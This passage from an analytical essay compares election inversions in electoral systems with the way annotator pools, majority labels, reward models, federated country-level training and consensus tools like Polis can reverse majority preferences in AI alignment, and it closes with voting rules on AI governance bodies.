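Countries that elect a parliament from single-member districts have the same two layers, usually with more equal blocks. In Britain in 1951, Labour won 48.8% of the vote, but the Conservatives and their allies won 321 of the 625 seats with 48.0%. Inversions can also happen when the vote isn't especially close. Canada's Liberals led the Progressive Conservatives by about 40% to 36% in 1979 but won only 114 seats to their rivals' 136. In 2019 and 2021, the Conservatives won more votes than the Liberals, but the Liberals won the most seats and formed the government.

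Friedman examined 679 elections in 28 democracies between 1900 and 2022 and found 53 inversions, or 7.8%. That is close to the American rate, but Friedman's definition covers a wider range of events. An election counts as an inversion if the parties that form the government won fewer votes combined than some party left out of it. In Denmark in 2015, for example, the Liberals governed alone with 19.5% of the vote, while the Social Democrats had 26.3% and more seats. Negotiation between parties produced that government, not the conversion of votes into seats.

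Friedman classifies only 13 of the 53 inversions as following necessarily from the election results. Another 38 depended on how parties formed a government afterward, and the other two were the German elections of July and November 1932, held in exceptional circumstances. The 13 are about 2% of all the elections. This probably understates how often layering reverses the popular vote, because some of the 38 also involved a reversal of votes and seats. In Britain in February 1974, for example, Labour won more seats than the Conservatives with fewer votes, but the Conservatives might still have stayed in office by forming a coalition.

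### Proportional representation

Proportional systems give parties seats in line with their votes, so they avoid most of the wasted votes in winner-take-all districts. But parties usually govern in coalitions, and a coalition with fewer votes than its rival can receive more seats. Miller (2012), in *Election Inversions under Proportional Representation*, defines an inversion as a case in which parties with a majority of the votes fail to win a majority of the seats.

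The political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard identified two possible reversals in Danish elections. In 1990, parties of the left won a bare majority of votes on the mainland, but the center-right won a clear majority of seats. Several small parties, most of them on the left, had fallen below the 2% of the vote needed to win seats. In 1971, the center-right narrowly won both votes and seats on the mainland, but three of the four members from Greenland and the Faroe Islands gave the left a majority in parliament. Miller finds the 1971 case less convincing because those territories had their own party systems, which makes it hard to assign their votes to either side.

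Miller then shows that an inversion is possible even with one national district and no minimum vote share for winning seats. Suppose three parties compete for 35 seats, and their exact proportional shares are 17.4, 10.3 and 7.3 seats. Rounding down assigns 34 seats. If the last seat goes to the party with the largest fraction left over, the first party gets 18 seats and a majority, although the other two parties together have 50.3% of the vote.

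Inversions of this kind also appear in election data from Israel and the Netherlands, which have relatively pure proportional systems. How much an inversion matters depends on whether the parties involved would ever work together. Ten parties can split into two camps in 511 ways, and if many of those splits are nearly even, rounding is likely to reverse a few. Most of these camps would never form a government, so counting all of them would exaggerate the practical risk.

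### How people react to an inversion

*The Effect of Electoral Inversions on Democratic Legitimacy* (Carey, Helmke and colleagues, 2021) tested whether inversions make Americans see a president as less legitimate. The researchers ran two survey experiments in the spring of 2020, with 3,395 and 7,749 participants. Each participant read about one possible result of that year's presidential election. The researchers randomly varied which party won and whether the winner had won or lost the popular vote, and by how much. Participants then rated whether the winner was rightful and legitimate and whether the victory was fair, and the researchers averaged the answers on a four-point scale.

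Winners who had also won the popular vote scored about 3.3. Inversion winners, who had lost it, scored about half a point lower in the first experiment and a third of a point lower in the second. In the first, the share of people who called the victory fair fell by 24 percentage points. Losing the popular vote by five points did hardly more damage than losing it by one, although the researchers had expected larger defeats to matter more.

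Most of the effect came from Democrats. Their ratings fell by 0.87 to 0.95 points in the first experiment and by 0.49 to 0.59 in the second. Republicans' ratings didn't change significantly in the first and fell by only about 0.1 in the second. Democrats were just as critical when their own candidate benefited, which suggests that they weren't simply judging by who won. But their party had lost both of the recent inversions. The experiments can't establish whether those losses caused the difference between the parties, or whether Republicans would react the same way after losing two such elections.

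Friedman studied real elections, using surveys that questioned the same people before and after the vote. In Canada, supporters of the losing side were more likely to become dissatisfied with democracy after an inversion than after an ordinary defeat. Clinton's supporters reacted similarly in 2016, losing confidence in the fairness of elections and in democratic principles. Trump's supporters gained more confidence than winners in ordinary elections did, so both sides' reactions widened the gap between them. The American data include only one inversion, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that was unusual about that election.

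### What carries over to AI feedback

The 40% estimate describes party contests across American states, so a developer shouldn't apply it to annotator pools or national panels. The reasoning about near ties does apply to them. If annotators are almost evenly divided and many pools each report a winner, the less popular answer wins about half the time. That risk falls as opinion becomes less even, but how quickly depends on how much the pools differ, which a developer would have to measure.

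Even a low reversal rate could affect many labels, because a preference dataset can contain 40,000 comparisons, while a country holds a presidential election only every four years. If layering reversed 5% of those comparisons, 2,000 labels would contradict the direct majority. Each reversal would matter much less than a reversed election. A developer who had kept the individual votes could count the reversals without running simulations.

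The number of annotators in each block corresponds to turnout. Suppose a developer surveys three countries with equal populations and weights each country's percentages equally.

| Country | Annotators | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Second | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Third | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Total | 600 | 280 | 320 |

B wins the direct count with 53% of the annotators, but A wins the average of the countries, also with 53%, because the third country's 40% support for A counts the same as any other country's result. This reversal occurs without winner-take-all rules or rounding. The same kind of mismatch accounts for the 10% risk of reversal that remained after the most extensive reforms to the Electoral College.

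However, the direct count is a weaker standard here than in an election. Voters decide whether to take part, whereas a developer decides how many annotators to recruit, and may have hired 400 in one country only because labor there was cheaper. If each sample represents its country well, averaging the countries' results gives a better estimate of what people across all three prefer. The developer has to decide whether the annotators count as individuals or represent their countries' populations before calling either result an inversion.

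The effects on legitimacy may not carry over as directly, because they depend on people knowing both results. Voters can compare the popular and electoral totals soon after an election, but participants in an AI survey would learn about a reversal only if the developer published a direct count alongside the layered one.

Annotation has no equivalent of parties or campaigns. Geruso and colleagues suggest that American popular margins have often been small partly because competition for votes tends to keep two parties close. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers face no such pressure, and how evenly they divide depends partly on which answers the developer shows them. Campaigns would also change their strategy if the Electoral College were reformed, so recounting old ballots is only a rough guide to how the new system would work. Recounting stored annotations under a new rule is a fair test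 of that rule, provided the annotators would have given the same answers under it.

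## What annotator pools and reward models do to disagreement

A developer can recount annotations only if it has kept them. Many developers instead combine several annotators' choices into one label, then fit a reward model that reduces many labels to one score per answer. Both steps discard disagreement, and combining the choices before fitting the model can change which answer scores highest.

Suppose again that three annotators rank three answers A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. When they compare A with B, three choose A and two choose B. If the developer keeps all five choices, the reward model learns from a 60–40 split. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the training data look the same as if all five had chosen A. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority labels and treat the lost detail as noise.

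### Why fitted scores follow total wins

Under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, an annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If an answer has won more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit. If it has won fewer, lowering the score does. At the best fit, each answer's actual wins therefore equal its predicted wins. When n annotators each compare every pair once, this gives

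wins of y = n × [sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over every other answer z].

Adding n/2 to both sides extends the sum to include y itself, because σ(0) is one half. The right side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with more wins has a higher score. An annotator gives an answer one win for each answer they rank below it, so its total wins equal its Borda count.

Ernst Zermelo found that actual and predicted wins must match, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the Borda result for RLHF, where one reward model pools people whose differences are unobserved.

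In the example, B has the most wins, and the fitted scores put it 0.30 above A, and A 1.24 above C.

| Preference | Annotators who hold it | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each answer's total wins but gets every pair wrong, and it favors B over A even though a three-to-two majority prefers A. This happens only because the scores have to fit several pairs at once. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the same method always favors the majority's answer when it has only one pair to fit.

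The Borda result also depends on balanced comparisons. If the developer asks annotators to compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score. Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, so near-duplicates can also unbalance the comparisons. A would rank first if the sample had three versions of A and three of B for every version of C, and annotators treated the versions of each answer as equally good.

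### How a majority label changes the winner

Now suppose the developer reduces each pair to a majority label before fitting the scores.

| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Total wins: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | 3–2 | 3–2 | 5–0 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Majority labels | A | A | B | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A now comes first. The people, their rankings, the pairs and the fitting method are the same, so the extra layer alone changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting scores to majority labels produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The gaps between the fitted scores also lose their meaning. As with a unanimous pool, no label contradicts the order A, B, C, so only the developer's limit keeps the gaps finite.

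A beats both rivals in a direct majority vote, so this isn't an inversion. The extra layer corrects the reward model by the majority standard but does harm by the Borda standard, because it counts B's unanimous win over C the same as A's one-vote win over B. A developer therefore has to choose which rule the system should follow before judging whether the layer is a fault.

The effect also depends on pool size. Suppose a large population divides 60–40 between the same two rankings, and the developer draws a small pool at random for each label. Pools of three prefer A to B about 65% of the time, and B still gets the highest score. Pools of five prefer A to B about 68% of the time, which puts A first. Let q be the share of labels that favor A over B, which is also the share that favor A over C. A's average wins then add up to 2q and B's to 2 − q, so A overtakes B when q exceeds two-thirds.

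### Whom the labels leave out

When annotators disagree, a majority label overrides some of them, and it can override some people much more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Diaz, 2021) measured how much each annotator agreed with the majority labels, beyond chance, on eight labeling tasks. Agreement was fairly even across annotators when they judged whether a text expressed joy, but when they judged sentiment, it was very low for about a third of the pool, or more than 450 people.

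Some of those people may have been careless or misunderstood the task. But a majority label treats a careless annotator the same as one with a different view, and once the developer deletes the individual labels, nobody can check which was which.

*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that in a dataset of potentially offensive posts whose annotators were 80% white, 17.4% of Black annotators disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. This is weak evidence of under-representation, because people who label more posts have more chances to disagree at least once. The paper found a clearer imbalance in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset in which each annotator has one vote per post but some label far more posts than others. One annotator contributed to 5,730 final labels, about 28% of the total.

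### When several answers are acceptable

A single label can also discard an answer that most people accept. A chatbot could reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce *preference-validity compression*, the reduction of several valid answers to one training target.

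Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts based on topics from local online discussions. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants then judged each answer separately as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted one answer and at least two accepted another. On those prompts, a system that keeps only the top answer would discard at least one other answer that most of the participants accepted.

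| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-Nano | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where its answer is the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts where a majority accepts its answer | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

Picking one winner per prompt makes DeepSeek's answers look four times as successful as Gemini's, although majorities accepted both models' answers almost equally often. However, 44 prompts had no unique top answer, so the first row depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

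Lenient judging is enough to explain the 79% figure, without any shared cultural viewpoint behind the discarded answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgment had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of shared cultural viewpoints. For example, some accepted an answer about using Malay in private companies because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

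The study does show how much the form of the question matters. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their 321 sets of judgments. If the researchers had made them choose a single favorite, the data would have recorded only that favorite each time, and not that participants found other answers acceptable too.

### What a single score can't represent

Keeping every annotator's choice only partly solves the problem, because a reward model can't set each answer's score independently to fit those choices. It converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features or an *embedding*, and calculates the score from them, so changing one answer's score can change the scores of others.

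A reward model can therefore contradict a unanimous preference, even without annotator pools. Suppose a model can score answers only by length, and everyone ranks a 500-word answer first, a 90-word answer second and a 100-word answer third. Two of the three comparisons favor a much longer answer, so the best fit rewards length and puts the 100-word answer above the 90-word one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this kind of failure can occur with a broad family of fitting methods when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

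Richer features can separate more answers, but they also expose more disagreement. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess error into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as identical, and the *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. The paper's example has three answers in a cycle, where two-thirds of choices favor the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. With one feature, the first and third answers look the same, so they must receive equal scores. A second feature separates them, but the scores still can't reproduce the preferences, because the gaps between scores add up to zero around the cycle, whereas the log-odds of the choices add up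 to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

In both cases, the best available scores are equal for all three answers, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison. Adding the second feature only moves this loss from the embedding term to the agreement term.

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic data and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which they take as evidence that using the most features isn't always best.

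However, if richer features preserve every distinction that coarser ones make, any scores available with the coarser features remain available. Adding features therefore can't raise the lowest achievable total unless the developer also restricts the scores. If the measured total rises, the cause must be such a restriction or imperfect fitting, not disagreement alone.

Majority labels make cycles much harder to fit. In the three-answer example, they turn each two-to-one preference into a certainty. The best-fitting scores are still equal, but their excess loss relative to the labels rises about twelvefold, from 0.057 to ln 2 (0.69).

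### The dispute over average welfare

Votes and wins leave out how much people benefit from an answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far training can fall short of the greatest average benefit. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case value of

best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves.

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the benefit they could have had. In the model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). A larger η means choices follow utilities more reliably.

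Suppose η is 5, and 30% of users assign utility 1 to answer A and 0 to answer B. The other 70% assign 0 to A and 0.2 to B. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, and the second chooses B 73% of the time. Overall, B wins 51.4% of comparisons, even though A's average utility (0.30) is 2.1 times B's (0.14).

The preference for A is five times as strong as the preference for B, but it moves people's choices only about twice as far from an even split. *The Sign Estimator* identifies the same problem in standard reward learning, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

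Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. *Nash learning from human feedback* matches this limit. It skips the reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about η for large η, even when training can move the system to any answer. When the system must stay close to its starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

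In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the set of answers that people compared and the set that the starting model tends to give. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in one set and its frequency in the other. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 3. When the two sets match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible result.

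Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the later one narrows the earlier result. RLHF can fail badly in theory, but a developer can avoid the worst failures by collecting comparisons on the kinds of answers the system already gives.

Most of this dispute isn't about layering. The limit of about η/2 applies even when everybody's comparisons go into a single pool, so removing separate pools or majority labels wouldn't remove it. The mismatch does involve a layer, because the reward model summarizes comparisons among one set of answers and the next stage applies that summary to another set. In the five-annotator example, B outscores A only because of the comparisons with C. If the starting model almost never gives answer C, those comparisons have little bearing on what the system should say, yet they determine which answer training favors.

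The balance between data sources also matters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that at the RLHF solution, the welfare effects of small changes cancel only on average across training sources, so a developer might still raise average welfare by giving one source more weight.

Worst-case ratios are a poor guide to typical losses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that could serve different groups different coffees.

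### Counting inversions between pools

To investigate many of these problems, a developer needs to know which annotator made each choice. If choices are split evenly between two answers, the totals are the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is divided between two strong, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can distinguish these cases under certain conditions, but only if the developer can link each person's choices.

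Annotator identities would also let researchers directly count inversions, cases where a majority of pools reverses a majority of people. The figures from Prabhakaran and colleagues and *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* measure only how often people disagree with a final label. Chua and colleagues' data can't provide the count because only three people judged each prompt.

To count how often pooling reverses a majority, a researcher would first record the direct majority for every comparison that enough people judged. The researcher would then group the annotators by the pools they actually worked in, or by country or age, and count the comparisons where most groups favor the other answer. Each annotator should stay in the same group throughout, so that any lasting clusters of opinion show up in the result.

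Random pools produce some inversions too, so the count needs a baseline. This table gives the share of random groupings that reverse a majority.

| Annotators per comparison | Direct vote | Reversed by random pools |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, in three pools of three | 5–4 | 21.4% |
| Nine, in three pools of three | 6–3 or wider | 0% |
| Fifteen, in three pools of five | 8–7 | 28.0% |
| Fifteen, in three pools of five | 9–6 | 6.0% |
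| Fifteen, in three pools of five | 10–5 or wider | 0% |

A much higher share from the real pools would mean that the developer's grouping of people made reversals more common. The researcher could then fit one reward model to the pools' labels and another to the individual choices, and check how often the two models rank the answers differently.

Suitable data are hard to find. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) collects eight datasets that identify annotators. In three of them, a few annotators labeled almost everything, which keeps the pools stable but may leave too few people to divide. In several others, a small group did most of the labeling, so many possible pools would rarely judge the same item. In one of the eight, annotators disagreed on only four of about 5,600 examples, so pooling could have reversed almost nothing.

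## How regional panels weigh people against groups

Annotator pools usually exist for a developer's convenience, so a developer who finds that they reverse majorities can stop using them. Countries and opinion groups are harder to set aside, because many people think a group's position deserves some weight of its own, however few members it has. Some AI training methods and public bodies are designed to give groups that weight, so they sometimes overrule a majority of individuals.

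### Training one model for many countries

Federated training lets several groups, called clients, shape one AI system without handing over their data. In 2025, Srewa and colleagues tested a version in which each client is a country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The dataset covers 2,554 multiple-choice questions and gives the share of each country's respondents who chose each option.

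Not every country answered every question, so a small model called PluralLLM fills the gaps. It uses a few of a country's recorded answers to estimate how people there would divide on another question. Training then repeats five steps.

1. A central server has its language model answer a batch of questions. For a question about Germany's influence in the EU, the model might give the four options shares of 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. In a separate task, it ranks the options.
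2. The server sends the answers to every client.
3. Each client compares an answer with PluralLLM's estimate for its country and turns the closeness of the match into a score, called a reward.
4. The clients return only their rewards, and the server combines them into a single reward for each answer.
5. The server adjusts the language model so that high-reward answers become more likely.

A respondent's view therefore passes through a national percentage, a prediction and a reward before it reaches the server. The researchers simulated the clients on their own machines, so no national body took part.

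### Combining the rewards

If r₁ to r_N are the rewards that N countries give an answer, the server can combine them in several ways.

- Average: (r₁ + … + r_N) / N
- Minimum: the lowest of the N rewards
- Maximum: the highest of the N rewards
- Alpha aggregation: (1/α) × ln[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

The developer chooses α. When α is zero, the last formula becomes the average. Large negative values bring it close to the minimum, and large positive values bring it close to the maximum. The table compares an answer that suits two of the three countries with one that suits all three moderately well.

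| Rule | Rewards 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | Rewards 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | Uneven |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Uneven |
| Alpha, α = −1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Uneven |
| Alpha, α = −5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Even |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | Even |

Training to raise the minimum is a *worst-group objective*. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes an earlier method of this type, MaxMin-RLHF. It trains a separate reward model for each group and updates the system using only the group that is doing worst at that moment. The team objects that this discards what the system could learn from the other groups' rewards.

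None of these rules takes population into account. The plain average gives equal weight to India and Australia, which are both in the survey data, although India has about 50 times as many people. The resulting imbalance in weight per person is far larger than the one between Wyoming and California in the Electoral College.

Srewa and colleagues also propose an adaptive rule, which gives each country its own α:

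ln[(e^(α₁r₁) + … + e^(α_N r_N)) / N], with α_g proportional to e^((1 − h_g) / 0.1).

Here h_g summarizes the rewards that country g has given so far, and the weights α₁ to α_N add up to 1. A country whose past rewards are 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. With many countries, most exponents are small, so the formula behaves much like a weighted average that favors countries the system has served badly. These weights don't depend on population either.

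### What the experiments found

The researchers measure evenness with a fairness index. For each question they calculate

1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the rewards / average reward)²),

and then average the results over all the questions. Equal rewards give an index of 1. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.86, but three rewards of 0.2 also give 1, so a system that serves every country equally badly has a perfect index. For this reason the researchers also report the average score and the score of the worst-served country.

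In the 2025 experiments, which used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the choice of rule often made almost no difference. One set of runs rewarded answers by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of shares. The researchers also measured the distance between the model's shares and each country's. All four rules (adaptive, minimum, average and maximum) produced a fairness index of 0.99, an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-country distance of 0.06.

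The design of the adaptive rule helps explain this. It switches to the plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9, and on these two measures the index was already 0.97 to 0.98 before reinforcement learning began. The adaptive rule therefore probably used the plain average for most of the training.

Ranking the options produced larger differences, but they didn't always favor the adaptive rule. On a score that gives credit for each option placed in its correct position, the adaptive rule had the highest average across countries, at 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging. Plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country, at 0.47 compared with 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the results table lists that number as the average over all countries. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew questions may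 be unusually easy to fit across groups.

For the follow-up, the team raised the switching point to 0.99 so that the adaptive rule, now named APPA, would stay active for most of training. They tested it on the country data and on a US survey that divides respondents by characteristics such as religion, income and party. The table shows the worst-served group's score under the plain average and then under APPA.

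| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ranking options | 0.359 → 0.461 (+28%) | 0.417 → 0.487 (+17%) | 0.353 → 0.429 (+22%) |
| Countries, predicting shares | 0.812 → 0.843 (+4%) | 0.802 → 0.834 (+4%) | 0.706 → 0.809 (+15%) |
| US groups, ranking options | 0.309 → 0.315 (+2%) | 0.270 → 0.285 (+6%) | 0.210 → 0.230 (+10%) |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 28% is partly due to a weak baseline. The Gemma model behind that figure scored 0.434 for its worst-served country before this training. Training with the plain average lowered that score to 0.359, so APPA's 28% gain over the plain average was only a 6% gain over the untrained model.

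When the models predicted US groups' shares, APPA raised the worst-group score by about 2% for Gemma and Llama. For Qwen, the minimum rule had a higher average score than APPA, 0.82 to 0.78. When Llama and Qwen ranked options, the minimum rule did slightly better than APPA for the worst-served US group. But on the country data, APPA did better than the minimum rule for the worst-served country in every test, even though the minimum rule targets that country directly.

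### Fairness between countries is not majority support

These studies measure fairness between groups by reporting how closely a model's answers match each country's and how much that varies. They don't check for inversions, where the trained model gives an answer that most respondents reject, which can occur even when the fairness index is 0.99.

The plain average can produce an inversion even when the countries have equal populations. Suppose 51% of people in each of two countries answer yes to a question, and 10% do in a third. Overall, 37% of people say yes. For a yes-or-no question, the follow-up's Wasserstein reward for each client is 1 minus the gap between the model's figure and the national one.

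| Rule | Yes share that earns the highest reward |
|---|---|
| Average | 51% |
| Minimum | 30.5% |
| Maximum | 51% or 10% |
| Direct count of people | 37% |

The average rule trains the model to report a narrow majority for yes, although almost two-thirds of people say no. The median country's figure has the smallest total gap, and moving the answer toward the third country would lose twice as much reward as it gained. Weighting the countries by population wouldn't help, because their populations are already equal. With cosine similarity, the best answer for the same countries is about 39% yes, so whether an inversion occurs can depend on how the clients measure closeness.

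Researchers could look for such cases by comparing a trained model's most likely answer to each question with the pooled answer. To pool the answers, they would need each country's number of respondents or its population, depending on whom they wanted the result to represent.

### Consensus across opinion groups

Federated training starts with groups that already exist. Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, instead finds groups in people's votes and multiplies their agreement rates to score each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which documents the method, estimates each rate as

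(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2),

so that a group with no votes yet counts as evenly split. The purpose is to prevent what the project calls "tyranny of the majority". A single small group that unites against a statement can keep its score low, even if every other group supports it unanimously.

Suppose there are two groups, one with 900 people and one with 100, and everybody votes.

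| | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Total supporters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement P | 90% | 20% | 830 | 0.18 |
| Statement Q | 60% | 60% | 600 | 0.36 |

Q wins although P has 230 more supporters. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, the guide to a similar tool, warns users about this: "This is not a majority vote!"

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the groups are fixed, the product ranks statements by the number of pairs of supporters who come from different groups. P has 810 × 20 = 16,200 such pairs and Q has 540 × 60 = 32,400. One more supporter of P in the small group would create 810 new pairs, while one more in the large group would create only 20. A person's influence therefore depends on how many members of the other group already support the statement.

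Multiplying the groups' agreement rates can, oddly, favor a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. Blair and colleagues consider 60 supporters spread over groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agree, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the small group agrees but only 30 people in the large one do, the product is higher, at 0.43. Another platform, Remesh, avoids this by using the lowest agreement rate among the groups, which is 60% in the first case and 43% in the second. Its groups are usually fixed in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project.

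It is also possible to protect small groups while still taking their size into account. Blair and colleagues analyze a family of scores for two groups,

(w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p),

where a₁ and a₂ are the agreement rates, w is the first group's share of the population, and p is at most 1. With p = 1 this is the direct share of supporters, and as p falls it approaches the lower of the two rates. Q always scores 0.60. P scores 0.83 when p is 1 and 0.67 when p is −1, so it still wins, but it falls to 0.53 and loses when p is −2. A developer who uses this formula has to decide how many people's support a small group's objection should outweigh.

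### Whether the public constitution overruled a majority

In Collective Constitutional AI, the cutoff for including a statement worked out to 0.723 for the product of the two opinion groups' support rates. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so each had to be at least 72.3%. Weighting the rates by group size (708 and 386 people) puts the lowest possible direct support for an included statement at about 82%. If the estimated rates were accurate, no principle that most voters opposed could have entered the constitution.

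The cutoff could exclude a statement while admitting a less popular one. A statement supported by all of the larger group and 72% of the smaller group would have 90% support overall but miss the cutoff. A statement supported by 73% of the larger group and all of the smaller group would have 83% support overall and be included.

This helps settle a disagreement over how to describe the process. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls it "a kind of rule by the majority", whereas Huang and colleagues say the formula protects people from the tyranny of the majority. Majority support was necessary but not sufficient for a statement to become a principle. In practice, the formula had little to protect against, because opinions were mostly lopsided. On the median statement, the gap between those who agreed and those who disagreed was 75 percentage points.

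More seriously, the result depends on how the software draws the groups. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to a survey of 2,836 French voters, who had marked every candidate they approved of in the 2007 presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, but the method ranked him 11th of 12. The winner had 43% approval and more concentrated support. The researchers attribute this to the particular clusters the software found. In similar data from 2002, the method ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement, with 30% approval, above Lionel Jospin, with 40%.

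Missing votes make the clusters even less reliable. When the researchers hid more than half of the French votes at random, the method's rankings differed noticeably from those it gave with complete data. They also hid votes by imitating how Polis chooses which statements to show people, and the rankings then tended to run opposite to the full-data ones when participation was low. People cast about 15% of the possible votes in a typical Polis dataset, and about 14% in Collective Constitutional AI, based on its 38,252 votes on 275 statements.

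The public constitution may still have been reliable, since the clusters matter less when participants broadly agree. Huang and colleagues published the anonymized votes, so a researcher could check by ranking the statements by direct support and counting how many would enter or leave the constitution. Blair and colleagues propose using many groupings instead of one. Each statement divides participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and the proposed scores average over all these divisions. In their tests, the resulting rankings were much more robust to missing votes.

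### Seats on AI governance bodies

Public bodies that oversee AI also have to choose between counting people and counting groups. The European Artificial Intelligence Board advises the European Commission and the EU's member states on applying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Article 65* of the Act (European Commission) gives each member state one representative, and the board's rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024) give each state one vote. The Commission's AI Office attends without a vote, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

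Germany and Malta have equal votes on the board, although Germany has about 150 times as many people. The board aims for consensus, which the chair can declare if no member objects. Any member can insist on a formal vote, which passes with a simple majority of all members, or 14 of 27. The 14 least populous member states could form that majority with about 12% of the EU's population.

The board also treats silence differently at meetings and in writing. At a meeting, a proposal needs a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. When the board decides in writing, a member who doesn't reply by the deadline counts as agreeing. If five states favored a proposal, eight opposed it and 14 took no part, it would fail at a meeting but pass in writing by 19 to eight.

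A vote of this kind can't be an inversion in the strict sense, because there is no popular vote to compare it with. Governments appoint officials as their representatives, and these officials don't report the results of national polls. The board's opinions are also advisory, so a majority of small states can't use them to bind the rest.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks similar, but its 40 members have no national votes to cast. Secretary-General António Guterres said that they serve "in their personal capacity", according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Their main task is an annual report that assesses existing research. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the nominees by country, including two each from Germany and the United States and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis,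 which has about 50,000 people. This distribution would be extremely unequal if these were national seats.

Countries did vote on who would sit on the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Guterres chose the nominees from more than 2,600 candidates and submitted them to the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. The United States requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States opposed (AP, 2026). The other 74 of the 193 members did not vote for or against it. The layering therefore occurs when members are appointed. Once the panel is at work, members from small countries have no more claim to speak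 for their countries than members from large ones do.

### Whether groups should count equally

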